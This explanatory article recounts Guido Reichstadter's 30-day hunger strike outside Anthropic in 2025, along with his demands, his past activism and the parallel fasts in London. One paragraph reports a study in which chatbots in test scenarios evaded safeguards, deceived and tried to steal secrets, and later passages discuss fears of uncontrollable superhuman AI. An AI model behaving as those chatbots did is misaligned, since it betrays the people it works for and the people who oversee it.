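# Guido Reichstadter's 2025 hunger strike outside Anthropic

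## Reichstadter and Anthropic before September 2025

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. For 30 days he took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He demanded that Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stop racing to build AI that exceeds human abilities, but the company did not respond publicly.

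Reichstadter set up a chalkboard beside his folding chair with the message "Stop the Race to General Intelligence!", according to a profile in the online magazine UnHerd (Morgan, 2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that equals or exceeds people at most mental tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of them. The AI race is the competition among companies and countries to build more capable AI first. *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the companies in the race in September 2025.

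Few people use these words strictly. A July press release from Stop AI (2025), the protest group that Reichstadter co-founded, equates AGI with "smarter-than-human AI", which is closer to superintelligence. In a 2026 interview with the American news programme Democracy Now!, Reichstadter described AGI as AI with essentially the full range of a human brain's cognitive abilities. Amodei dislikes the term and has called it a "marketing term" (Wilkins, *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*), but Benjamin Mann, another Anthropic co-founder, has used it, predicting AGI as early as 2027 or 2028. Reichstadter and people at Anthropic both thought that AI of roughly this kind could arrive soon.

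### Anthropic in 2025

Amodei left OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees. He wanted to build a model that people could trust more, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). By 2025 Anthropic was among the most valuable start-ups in the world. On 2 September, the second day of the hunger strike, Anthropic (2025) announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. This was roughly triple its valuation in March, which Tech.eu's *Anthropic raises $13 billion at $183 billion valuation* (2025) gave as $61.5 billion.

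Anthropic's executives talked about the dangers of AI more than most of their competitors did. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) describes the company, and Amodei in particular, as publicising the risks of AI while continuing to build it. Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. In June 2025 the company released a study in which chatbots in fictional test scenarios evaded safeguards, used deception and tried to steal corporate secrets. On 27 August, five days before Reichstadter began his protest, it reported that criminals had used Claude for large-scale hacking and extortion. The 17 victims included health care companies and emergency services, Zhou notes.

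Amodei has also argued that the company holds itself back. At an event of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank, he said that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months. It had the model shortly before ChatGPT came out, but was unsure how safe it was and did not want to "kick off a race". He thought the delay had cost Anthropic business. He also pointed to its responsible scaling policy, under which the company measures categories of risk as its models grow and has to tighten security and its rules for release at set thresholds. This is Amodei's own account, but it describes a concrete loss. The delay affected only one product, at a time when Anthropic had none on the market. After launching Claude in 2023, the company grew very quickly.

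In 2025, Reichstadter relied on two statements Amodei had made in 2023. The first was a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Amodei among the signatories, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, but no leader from Meta did. The sentence contains no probability estimate or specific policy proposal, which probably helps explain why so many rival executives signed it.

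The second statement, which does contain a probability, comes from The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*, a podcast interview released on 6 October 2023. A chapter titled "Probability of AI Catastrophe" begins about 98 minutes in. The technology newsletter Newcomer quoted Amodei's answer that month. He put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 percent.

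People have often overstated that estimate. *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023), an article on the partisan American site NewsBusters, reported it as a one-in-four chance of AI wiping out humanity. That uses only the top of the range and replaces catastrophe with extinction. Many people could survive a catastrophe, which would presumably include a permanent dictatorship or a very bad pandemic. Amodei gave a similar answer on 17 September 2025, while Reichstadter was sitting outside his office. At a summit in Washington, an Axios interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75. This answer left out the lower end of his earlier range and described the bad outcome more vaguely.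 Neither of his estimates is of extinction, but both are very high for the head of a company to give about the technology it builds.

### Reichstadter's earlier protests

Reichstadter had been breaking rules for reasons of conscience for more than twenty years. He joined the US Marines out of high school and was a reservist as the Iraq War approached in 2003. He told Democracy Now! that he had refused to train or deploy, and had said the Marines could let him go or jail him. He later ran a jewellery business in Florida.

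He says he began worrying about AI around the same time, about 25 years before that 2026 interview, when he first heard that AGI might be possible. He said everyone then thought it might be hundreds of years away. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the progress behind it changed his mind about the timing. Until then, he protested about other issues.

In April 2022 he went without food for 14 days outside the offices of Daniella Levine Cava, the mayor of Miami-Dade County, to demand that she declare a climate emergency. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* and Morgan both report this fast. The strike at Anthropic took much the same form, with one man fasting outside the workplace of one named person and demanding something that person had the power to do. By September 2025 he had experience of going two weeks without food, but not four weeks.

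His next cause was abortion. In May 2022 someone leaked a draft of the Supreme Court decision that would overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had established a constitutional right to abortion. Dawson's *Father atop a DC bridge to protest Supreme Court* reports that Reichstadter worked with the campaign Rise Up 4 Abortion Rights and that police arrested him for attaching himself to the barricades around the court building. On 24 June, the day of the final decision, he climbed an arch of the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge, about a mile from the court. He stayed there overnight without water because his bottle had rolled off the bridge when he first got up. The city closed the bridge, which carries as many as 77,000 commuters a day, and tens of thousands of people followed his livestreams. Police arrested him when he came down. DCist (2022), a local news site reporting at the time,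 says the protest lasted 28 hours. The figure of 24 hours given on Democracy Now! four years later appears to be rounded, or perhaps taken from Dawson's interview, which took place when he had been up there for about 24 hours and had no plan to leave.

From the bridge, he also said he wanted crowds to occupy the big cities and bring "the function of government and the economy to a halt peacefully", rather than march with signs for a couple of hours and go home. He said disruption on that scale "gives you a bargaining position", and that once out of jail he would start an organisation for illegal, non-violent direct action on abortion rights. Two years later he helped found an organisation that used those methods for a different cause.

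Accounts disagree about when Reichstadter moved to San Francisco. Zhou writes that he put a 20-year career on hold and moved there in 2022 to warn people about AI, while Reichstadter and Morgan both say he moved in 2024. The later date is almost certainly right. In June 2022 both DCist and Dawson described him as a Miami man, and ChatGPT, which he says made the danger feel close, was not released until the end of that year. Both reports also gave his age as 42, which fits the 45 that most reporters gave in September 2025 and rules out the 56 given in one account of the strike.

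### Stop AI and the blockades of OpenAI

In San Francisco, Reichstadter worked with Sam Kirchner, a younger activist he had met through Pause AI. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts had signed a letter asking companies to pause further development of advanced AI, and Pause AI organised members of the public to support the same idea. Its code of conduct prohibits violence and requires members to obey applicable laws. At its American branch's protests, a volunteer makes sure that nobody obstructs the pavement.

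People worried about AI had mostly worked from the inside, with laboratories, research centres and think tanks, and Morgan explains that they were cautious because they feared rowdier campaigning would damage their credibility. Kirchner and Reichstadter thought the emergency called for civil disobedience, meaning open, non-violent lawbreaking of the kind Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil had used in Britain over the climate. Pause AI did not allow this. According to Morgan, the two men bonded over the idea, and a new group followed.

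The new group, Stop AI, grew in 2024 out of "No AGI", a hashtag and loose network on social media, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Transformer names Kirchner and Reichstadter as the founders, while the group's July 2025 press release lists a third, Derek Allen. The two organisations differed in their aims as well as their methods. A pause can end, for instance once researchers have shown that a system is safe, whereas Stop AI wanted a permanent and binding international ban on AGI and superintelligence.

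Stop AI argued on its website that non-violent movements can reach their goals quickly when enough people cooperate. But its own actions involved only a handful of people, and its early strategy relied on the same few getting arrested repeatedly. According to a Stop AI court notice, Kirchner and Reichstadter blocked the road in front of an OpenAI building in San Francisco on 12 September 2024, and blocked the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October.

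They also wanted a trial. According to the notice, they would plead necessity, a defence open to people who break a law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. They would say they had blocked the doors because "OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone". A trial would have put that claim before a jury, and an acquittal would have made further blockades much easier to defend. The notice gave a trial date of 6 January 2025 but said the court would most likely postpone it.

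The best-known blockade took place on Saturday 22 February 2025. Stop AI announced beforehand that at least six of its people were ready to be arrested for a sit-in at OpenAI's entrance, and demanded that the company shut down and the government permanently ban AGI, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. The San Francisco District Attorney later said, based on court testimony and evidence, that protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's Third Street offices and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called 911 to have them removed. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property, but some refused to move. Police arrested three people, including Reichstadter. A KQED photograph shows police ordering other protesters and reporters to stand back during the arrests. The criminal case was still open when the hunger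 strike ended.

Five months later he was still one of the group's public faces. The press release of 24 July 2025, for a protest outside OpenAI the next day, lists him as a co-founder and press contact. Morgan dates his departure to August 2025 and attributes it to internal disputes. However, in an April 2026 post on X, reported by Fortune (2026), Stop AI said that it had removed both Reichstadter and Kirchner in 2025. The group was facing questions from the press about its record at the time, so it had some reason to stress its distance from former members. Someone who has fallen out with an organisation also has some reason to say that he left. No independent account establishes which version is right. Both are compatible with a departure in August, so reports of the hunger strike that call him the leader of Stop AI were a few weeks out of date. He was acting on his own when he began the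 strike outside Anthropic, a company that the group had not blockaded.

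## What he asked of Anthropic and why

### The letter, the statement and the sign

Reichstadter left a letter addressed to Amodei with the security guard in the lobby of Anthropic's building. He told Zhou that he did this on 2 September, while The San Francisco Standard and Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) put it on the first day of the protest. These may well be the same day, since some reporters counted the strike from 2 September, the day after the Labor Day holiday.

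These accounts of the letter's contents all come from Reichstadter. He asked Amodei to halt Anthropic's work on the technology and do all he could to end "the race that he's participating in", and said he would wait outside for an answer. In the version he gave Zhou, he also asked that Amodei, if unwilling to stop, meet him "face-to-face as a human being" and explain why he felt he had the right to put society in danger.

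The public statement appeared on X on 3 September and also on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss the risks of AI. Reichstadter addressed it to Anthropic's management, directors and employees, without naming Amodei. He called on them to stop their "reckless actions", repair the harm they had already caused, do everything they could to stop the race, and make sure the public knew how much danger it was in. He also asked everyone who understood the risk to say so openly and to act as though the emergency were real. Wilkins, in *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*, quotes his claim that AI was already "being used to inflict serious harm on our society today". Reichstadter did not specify these harms or how Anthropic could repair them, and he left out the request for a meeting.

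The shortest version of what he asked was on the chalkboard. Morgan reports that on the first day its call to stop the race began with the words "Hunger Strike Day 1, Anthropic". The sign named the company, though most people who read it would have been walking along Howard Street. Its call to stop the race could mean leaving the race, which Anthropic could do alone, or ending it, which Anthropic could not do alone. In the letter he asked for both.

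### Three demands and a condition for ending the fast

Nearly two weeks into the strike, Reichstadter told The San Francisco Standard that he had three demands. He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to halt the global AI race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain why he believes he has the right to risk other people's lives.

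Reichstadter objected to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the work of building the next ones, because the companies were trying to make these models fully general and superhuman. He did not want Anthropic to give up AI entirely, and told Business Insider that "great things could be done with very limited systems", which he thought did not carry the same risks. This exception would not have covered Anthropic's main product, a general model that the company keeps making more capable.

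Of the three demands, only the one about negotiations deals with Anthropic's competitors. Reichstadter told Zhou that he wanted the world's superpowers to agree to prohibit the development of advanced AI. A company cannot sign a treaty, but it can lobby for one and fund some of the preparatory work, and its chief executive can publicly call for one.

His condition for eating again was much more modest. The Standard reported that he would continue until Amodei agreed to meet him. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," he told Wilkins on day nine, and he wanted that explanation "to my face". SFGATE's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* gives the same two options. Business Insider reported more loosely that he would stay until the company responded to his concerns. A written reply from a press officer might have met that condition,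 but not the others. By any of these accounts, Amodei could have ended the hunger strike without changing what Anthropic was building.

### His argument

Reichstadter argued, roughly, that the people building advanced AI must either stop or justify themselves, because they admit that it could cause a catastrophe, they have no workable plan for controlling it, and the people whose lives are at risk have not agreed to this.

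Reichstadter told The Standard that Anthropic was building technology "that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk". This is close to accurate, given the extinction statement Amodei had signed and his own estimates of the risk. But those estimates covered AI built by any company. Amodei did not say how much of the risk came from Anthropic, and he presumably thinks the company reduces the total.

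The worry is also common outside the companies' leadership. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, cited by Fortune (2026), the typical respondent put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a figure close to 10 percent in 2026.

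Some people thought Reichstadter was taking the companies too literally. In the day-three article, Wilkins points to scholars who said that AGI was probably decades away, if it ever came, and that technology companies talked up a race to keep investors, frighten regulators and win defence contracts. The claim that AGI is decades away has since become much harder to defend. Exaggerating the danger of its own product for money would hardly excuse a company from explaining itself.

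Reichstadter said that none of the companies had "any practical roadmap for how to control that power once they build it". According to SFGATE, he worried that rogue actors would use AI to make extremely deadly biological weapons, and that AI could gradually displace people from governments and other institutions while consuming the resources they need to survive. He told Zhou that safeguards would not be enough, because if a model could design biological weapons, somebody would eventually find a way to make it do so.

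Anthropic's responsible scaling policy was a useful plan of a sort, but it was not a method for controlling a system far more capable than the people in charge of it, and no company had shown that it had one. Anthropic's own reports from that summer, on misbehaving chatbots and criminal users, gave Reichstadter some support, though they concerned much weaker systems than the ones he feared most. Zhou quotes Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, who thought that a future AI might be wily enough to outfox people but that this was "not the current state of affairs". Reichstadter answered that nobody could predict when that would change. He thought that the decisive breakthrough might be "sitting in the minds of one of these engineers right now", and that an agreement reached after it would come too late.

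His moral argument was about consent. He told Wilkins that "none of these companies have a right to do what they're doing" because they were knowingly endangering his life, his family's and everyone else's. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar point in February 2026. Morgan quotes him saying that governments were failing in their duty if they let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

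A strict rule against putting others at risk without their consent would prohibit far too much, including driving and air travel. But those risks are tiny compared with the one Reichstadter fears, and legislatures and regulators decide which of them to allow. His complaint is stronger if it is that they have made no such decision about a risk this large. A defender of the companies could reply that people who would benefit from advanced AI have not consented to going without it either. Wilkins notes Amodei's prediction that human-level AI could help cure most mental illness and relieve mass poverty. Reichstadter called the benefits speculative. The harms are also somewhat speculative, but a delayed cure is much easier to recover from than extinction.

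If all of this is right, it seems clear that the builders owe people an explanation, but less clear that any one of them has to stop. If Anthropic had shut down its frontier work in September 2025 while its competitors carried on, the risk to Reichstadter's family might have fallen a little, stayed about the same or risen, depending on how much good Anthropic was doing by taking part.

### Anthropic's case for building frontier AI

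Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, so it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. On this view, even a company that took the danger entirely seriously would be making a mistake if it stopped alone.

Amodei has set out parts of this reasoning himself in an essay on his website, where he describes a "dilemma" for people who wanted to handle AI responsibly. They strongly suspected that within a few years AI would reshape policy as completely as nuclear weapons had reshaped geopolitics, but Congress can take several years to act. In that time, he writes, AI can go from an amusing toy to a "full country of geniuses". This is also a problem for Reichstadter's demand about negotiations, because superpowers do not usually agree on treaties faster than Congress passes laws.

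In January 2026, a few months after the strike, Amodei published an essay called *The Adolescence of Technology*. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not be 'Mature' Enough for Advanced AI* quotes him describing a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable", and remarks drily that his company will keep developing AI. The AI blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's previous statements, so it probably reflects what he would have told Reichstadter in September.

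Reichstadter called the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway "a myth" and "self-serving". The second charge is easy to support, because a company can use the argument to justify doing what will also make it very rich, and so can any rival that considers itself the careful one. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the argument, but it does not make it false.

The claim that AGI can't be stopped looks broadly true for a single company, because four or more competitors were working on the same thing. For all the companies and governments together, it is false, or at least unproven, because they could stop if they agreed to. In a thread on the LessWrong page of Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, someone replied "Nope" to "AGI is coming whether you like it or not," reasoning that the companies could not go ahead if the public knew what many of the forum's users know. The same person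 asked what good it does for Anthropic to build a system that kills everyone slightly before OpenAI would have.

Amodei's reason for holding back the first version of Claude, the fear of starting a race, also supports Reichstadter's argument. If one company's release can speed up the others, then Anthropic can help set the pace. Many people in the industry seem to agree that the pace can be chosen. In July 2026, according to Fortune, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

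### Why he chose Anthropic

Reichstadter held his hunger strike outside the company that talks most about safety. Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher from France who makes videos about AI policy, thought Anthropic might be the better choice for a protest. He wrote this in a LessWrong comment a few hours before he began his own hunger strike at Google DeepMind in London. He agreed that Anthropic was the more safety-conscious company and that, at first glance, it would make more sense to protest against the most reckless one.

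His reasons were mostly practical. Stop AI had already got into trouble for blockading OpenAI, so security there would probably have removed Reichstadter sooner. Many of Anthropic's employees cared about safety, and a hunger striker at the entrance would start arguments among them. Trazzi believed that such employees and Amazon, a major investor, had been the two main pressures on the company over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024. Amodei had presented himself as unusually open about the risks, and would look inconsistent if he treated the protester badly. Trazzi also thought that Anthropic's leaders were much more likely than OpenAI's to agree to a meeting, and that a strike at one company could lead to strikes at others.

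These are Trazzi's reasons, and Reichstadter may not have shared all of them, but his statements during the strike fit at least two. He repeatedly pointed out that Amodei himself acknowledged the danger. He also had hopes for Anthropic's staff. The Standard reported a video call with Denys Sheremet, who had joined Trazzi in London, in which Reichstadter told the biblical story of Abraham persuading God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people could be found there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," Reichstadter said.

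Protesting at the company whose chief executive is most candid about the risks gives other chief executives a reason to say less. But Reichstadter had spent the previous year blocking the doors of OpenAI, so he could not fairly be accused of targeting only Anthropic.

### Trazzi's conditional pause

Trazzi supported Reichstadter but asked for a conditional pause instead. In his public statement, he asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to say publicly that the company would halt the development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. He told Business Insider that Hassabis should promise not to *release* any more frontier models if the others also stopped. That is a weaker request, since a company could keep training better models and using them internally.

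The Standard wrongly reports that Trazzi was asking for this "like Reichstadter". Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop regardless of what anyone else did, and to work on stopping the others as well.

His version would have been very expensive for Anthropic. The investors who had just put $13 billion into the company were paying largely for models that did not exist yet. If Anthropic had sold only limited systems, it might have survived, but it would have been much smaller, and competitors would have taken most of its customers. The meeting would have taken perhaps an hour of Amodei's time, with some risk of producing awkward quotations and encouraging other hunger strikes outside his office.

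Trazzi asked very little of Google DeepMind. Hassabis only had to make a statement, and the company would not have had to halt anything until every major rival agreed. One objection is that they never would agree without pressure from governments, so the promise would never take effect. Trazzi hoped the promises would build on one another. If enough leaders made them publicly, he told Business Insider, "then you get global coordination around a pause". Each promise would make it harder for the remaining companies to say they were racing only because everyone else was.

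Even so, a serious promise of this kind needs a way to check that the others have stopped, and Trazzi's one-sentence request did not include one. Anthropic later took up that problem in a text from its Anthropic Institute, quoted in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026). The Institute wrote that if systems for verifying a slowdown existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other leading developers verifiably did the same. This expectation is weaker than a promise, but it is much closer to what Trazzi asked of Google DeepMind than to what Reichstadter asked of Anthropic.

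## The thirty days of the strike

Reichstadter ate his last meal, chicken and pasta, on the evening of Sunday 31 August, according to The San Francisco Standard. Within two days he was sitting on Howard Street with his chair and chalkboard, and had left his letter to Amodei with the guard in Anthropic's lobby. Business Insider reported that he delivered the letter to Amodei's desk, but he told The Standard that he got only as far as the lobby. It is unclear whether Amodei read it.

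On the third day of the strike, Reichstadter seemed to Wilkins to be fasting alone, but by the end of that week someone else was fasting in London.

### Counting the days

Reports differ by a day or two on how long he had been fasting because they count from different dates. The Standard and Morgan place him outside Anthropic on 1 September, while The Verge, a technology news site, places him there from 2 September. He told Zhou that he delivered the letter on 2 September and told Business Insider that he delivered it on the first day of his protest, which suggests that the protest began on 2 September. All accounts agree that he had stopped eating by 1 September.

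The number on his sign also fits a count starting on 2 September. SFGATE described a Tuesday, which must have been 9 September, as the eighth day of the protest. Zhou interviewed him on the ninth day and took a photograph of him dated 10 September. If 1 September had been day one, those dates would have been the ninth and tenth days.

The sign read "Day 15" on what The Verge called his 17th day without eating. Both numbers fit 16 September if The Verge counted 31 August as the first day, although he ate dinner that evening. On 16 September, he had gone 16 days since his last meal.

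| Date in 2025 | Days since last meal | Strike day | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday 31 August | 0 | none | Last meal, in the evening |
| Tuesday 2 September | 2 | 1 | Letter delivered, by his account to Zhou |
| Tuesday 9 September | 9 | 8 | SFGATE's description of him outside the office |
| Wednesday 10 September | 10 | 9 | Zhou's photograph |
| Tuesday 16 September | 16 | 15 | Probable date of The Verge's "17th day" |
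| Wednesday 1 October | 31 | 30 | End of the strike |

Morgan's description of the sign as reading "Day 1" on 1 September does not fit, because it would make 9 September the ninth day. Morgan was writing more than five months later and may have combined The Standard's date with a picture of the sign. Alternatively, Reichstadter may have set up on the holiday and restarted the count when people returned to work.

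If 2 September is counted as day 1, day 30 is 1 October. The fast itself would also have lasted 30 days if Reichstadter went without food for all of September and ate again on 1 October.

### On Howard Street

Reichstadter protested outside Anthropic from about 11 a.m. to 5 p.m., according to The Verge. Each day he updated the number on the chalkboard. By Friday 12 September, when a reporter from The Standard visited, more signs warning about AI surrounded him.

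He spent some of the time talking to people who stopped. In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, a recorded conversation posted on LessWrong, he says he has spoken to hundreds or thousands of people on the street, and that many immediately agreed that AI was going to "end up killing us all". He seems to be including his other street campaigning as well as the strike. This is weak evidence of public opinion, because people who stop beside a sign like his are more likely to agree with it, but he evidently did not have to explain the idea from scratch.

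SFGATE describes Reichstadter drinking from a bottle of water that a construction worker working in Anthropic's building had given him. On 12 September Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, sat with him and told The Standard that she might begin her own hunger strike. She had started worrying about AI about three months earlier, when she met Reichstadter and other activists at a protest at Travis Air Force Base against the Trump administration's immigration policies. Her concerns were broader than his and included jobs, data privacy and the energy that data centres use.

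He generally said he was well. About a week in, he told Business Insider he was "feeling good", and that he had felt able to keep going at the end of his two-week fast in Miami. On strike day eight, SFGATE found him hunched in a rollator, a wheeled walking frame with a seat. The next day he told Wilkins he was "holding up okay". Wilkins notes that he was by then well into ketosis, in which the body burns fat for energy without food. His assessments are probably a little too cheerful, since he wanted to continue and had no reason to give anyone grounds for moving him. The rollator suggests that six hours a day on the pavement was already hard, though he may have used it only because it was a more comfortable seat.

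He was also getting impatient. On day nine he asked Wilkins why everyone was sitting still while the companies endangered them, and then proposed going to lock the companies' doors. He had done that at OpenAI in February, and told Business Insider he expected to go on trial for it in September. He was still awaiting trial when Morgan's profile came out in February 2026.

### The fasts in London

Michaël Trazzi began his hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters on 5 September. Reichstadter told Wilkins that he and Trazzi had not coordinated the protests beforehand. Trazzi said he was there to support Reichstadter, and thought he probably would not have been outside DeepMind without the strike in San Francisco. Trazzi used the same kind of numbered sign as Reichstadter.

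Denys Sheremet, a student from Amsterdam, flew over and joined Trazzi a day or so later. Sheremet, Trazzi and Reichstadter each published a statement. Sheremet's repeats Trazzi's request for a conditional pause almost word for word but, unlike the other two, sets a time limit. He said he would stay for "one to three weeks unless Google acts", so he could stop after that without having won or given up.

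Employees seem to have been friendlier to Trazzi than to Reichstadter. Trazzi said people from Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony had stopped to support him. He also thought the London fast was relatively safe because it had been short so far, and said medics near King's Cross would help quickly if something went wrong.

Trazzi fainted, and two doctors advised him to stop. On Thursday 11 September, about a week after he began, he announced on X that his hunger strike was over "but the movement continues". The next afternoon, The Standard's reporter went to Howard Street expecting to watch a call between Reichstadter and Trazzi, and learned from Reichstadter that Trazzi had stopped.

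On Saturday morning, two days after another hunger striker had collapsed, the reporter saw a friendly call between Reichstadter and Sheremet. Reichstadter had gone without food for roughly two weeks and Sheremet for roughly one. They compared ways of getting the attention of AI executives and consoled each other. Reichstadter advised the younger man on what to take during the fast, then told him the story of Sodom. "Keep it up," Sheremet said before they hung up.

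Sheremet lasted 16 days, well within the limit he had set. ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover* says that he ended his fast on 23 September, while Decrypt, a technology and cryptocurrency news site, says Monday, which was the 22nd. Monday fits better with a start on about 6 September. ThePrint is Indian, and late Monday evening in London was already Tuesday in India, which may explain the difference.

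### Past two weeks

In mid-September Reichstadter passed his longest previous fast, in Miami, which had lasted 14 days by most accounts, though he told Business Insider it was 15. The LessWrong interview took place on day 16 of the strike, 17 September by the count on the sign. Amodei gave his 25 percent estimate in Washington the same day.

Reichstadter could still talk at length. The recording runs for about an hour, possibly longer, and covers his background, social status in San Francisco, fundraising, how long the strike would last and why he thought courage mattered more than rational argument. He said he could not live with himself if he let society "sleepwalk into disaster". Asked why Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on extinction from AI, was not on hunger strike, he replied that people "can find many different reasons not to do things".

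Reichstadter's model was the American civil rights movement. He said that police arrested 5,000 schoolchildren during the children's march in Birmingham in 1963, and argued that the march changed how the whole country saw segregation and led directly to the Civil Rights Act. The example is a good one for protest in general but less useful for a hunger strike by one man, since Birmingham was hard to ignore in large part because so many children were in jail.

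He also recommended a Stop AI website to viewers, so he still wanted to send people to the group's ideas after his departure.

The interviewer was probably Samuel Shadrach, a 24-year-old from Bengaluru. ThePrint reports that Shadrach was livestreaming his own hunger strike against superintelligence on YouTube and interviewed Reichstadter on his channel. Shadrach had graduated from the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi in 2023. ThePrint also calls him a Berkeley graduate, apparently because he had completed an AI safety programme there under the researcher Dan Hendrycks.

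Shadrach had no company to sit outside, but said he was willing to go to one if somebody solved his visa and funding problems, which he estimated would cost $20,000. He wanted a binding treaty, particularly between the United States and China, to halt the development of superintelligence. He committed to fasting for at least 18 days and said he would not fast to death, though he might consider it if superintelligence were more likely than not to arrive within a year.

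His audience worried more about him than about AI. A viewer of his day 12 video commented that the fast wasn't working and that it would be irrational to continue. ThePrint reported that he was on day 13 and still fasting on the Friday, when he posted that "nutrient deficiencies are probably wrecking me". This is a problem for a hunger strike about a danger to everybody else, because the striker's health is visibly getting worse and people respond to that first.

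According to the same article, Reichstadter was on day 23 of the strike, which would have been 24 September. He still had no answer from Amodei.

### The medical danger

A month without food can kill or cause permanent damage. Vitamins and electrolytes protect against some of the dangers of starvation, but they supply no energy or protein, so the body keeps consuming its own fat and muscle, including heart muscle.

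Two other hunger strikes of similar length show how dangerous going without food for this long can be. Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, refused food in prison from 31 March to 23 April 2021. His doctors said this had left him near death, according to Michigan Public (2021), and DW's *Kremlin critic Alexei Navalny ends hunger strike* (2021) reports that doctors from outside the prison warned him that continuing would threaten his life. Maja T., a German held in Hungary, stopped after 40 days in July 2025. *Maja T. stops hunger strike following 40 days* (2025) cites people close to the prisoner as saying that Maja T.'s heart rate had fallen below 30 beats a minute and that permanent organ damage was possible.

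Reichstadter's fast was about a week longer than Navalny's and ten days shorter than Maja T.'s, but neither is a close match. Navalny and Maja T. were both in custody, and Navalny was already ill when he stopped eating, having survived a nerve-agent poisoning the year before. Reichstadter could stop on any day and could go to a hospital. Trazzi, who was 29, was also free to stop, but he fainted within a week.

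Eating again after weeks of starvation is also dangerous. A sudden return to normal meals can cause refeeding syndrome, a sharp drop in phosphate and other minerals in the blood that can stop the heart. On medical advice, Navalny planned to return to food over 24 days, about as long as he had gone without it.

### Anthropic's silence

Anthropic did not immediately respond when Business Insider asked for comment in the first full week of September. The Standard reported that the company had still said nothing in public by the weekend of 13 September. Morgan wrote in February 2026 that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had responded to the strikes. Reichstadter did not get the meeting he had asked for.

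Anthropic seems to have left him alone. Business Insider, Zhou and The Standard mention no attempt by guards or police to move him, and he kept returning to the same place for a month. This was decent and also prudent, since removing a starving man from the pavement would have brought much worse publicity than ignoring him.

Those three reports do not describe any conversation between him and an Anthropic employee either. Many employees must have walked past him, some every day, and a few may well have stopped to talk without a reporter hearing about it. If so, no public statement of support followed, and he was hoping for more than a statement when he talked about finding ten people of integrity inside the company.

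### How it ended

Reichstadter ended his strike on Wednesday 1 October. Decrypt reported that he stopped on a Wednesday after 30 days, and Blockchain.News' *30-Day Hunger Strike Ends at Anthropic HQ* (2025), which summarised that report on Saturday 4 October, shows that the Wednesday was 1 October. Morgan and a later Futurism article also give the length as 30 days. Blockchain.News noted that Decrypt's report contained no policy commitments or other action by Anthropic.

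Reichstadter had told The Standard that he would continue indefinitely until Amodei agreed to meet him, but he ended the strike without that agreement. According to Blockchain.News's summary of Decrypt, the reason he gave was that the fight for safe AI would move to new tactics. That is consistent with what he had said on day nine about locking doors. His health or the appeal of stopping at a round number may also have played a part, but both are guesses.

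His closing statement was angrier than his opening one. Morgan quotes him writing that people with everything at stake "cannot stand by while this malignant conspiracy" against the human race flourishes. "Conspiracy" is an odd word for a competition that the companies advertise, and whose dangers several of their chief executives had acknowledged in a signed public statement. In September he had appealed to the people at Anthropic, but now he accused the "corrupt and inept governments of this world" of aiding and protecting the companies.

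## How the strike was judged and what followed

### Critics who shared his fear

Some of the sharpest criticism of the hunger strike came from people who also thought AI might kill everyone. Mikhail Samin talked to Reichstadter before it began and thought Reichstadter had no realistic idea of how it would change anything. Samin admired the courage of the hunger strikers in San Francisco and London, but wished they had never started and publicly asked them not to risk their lives.

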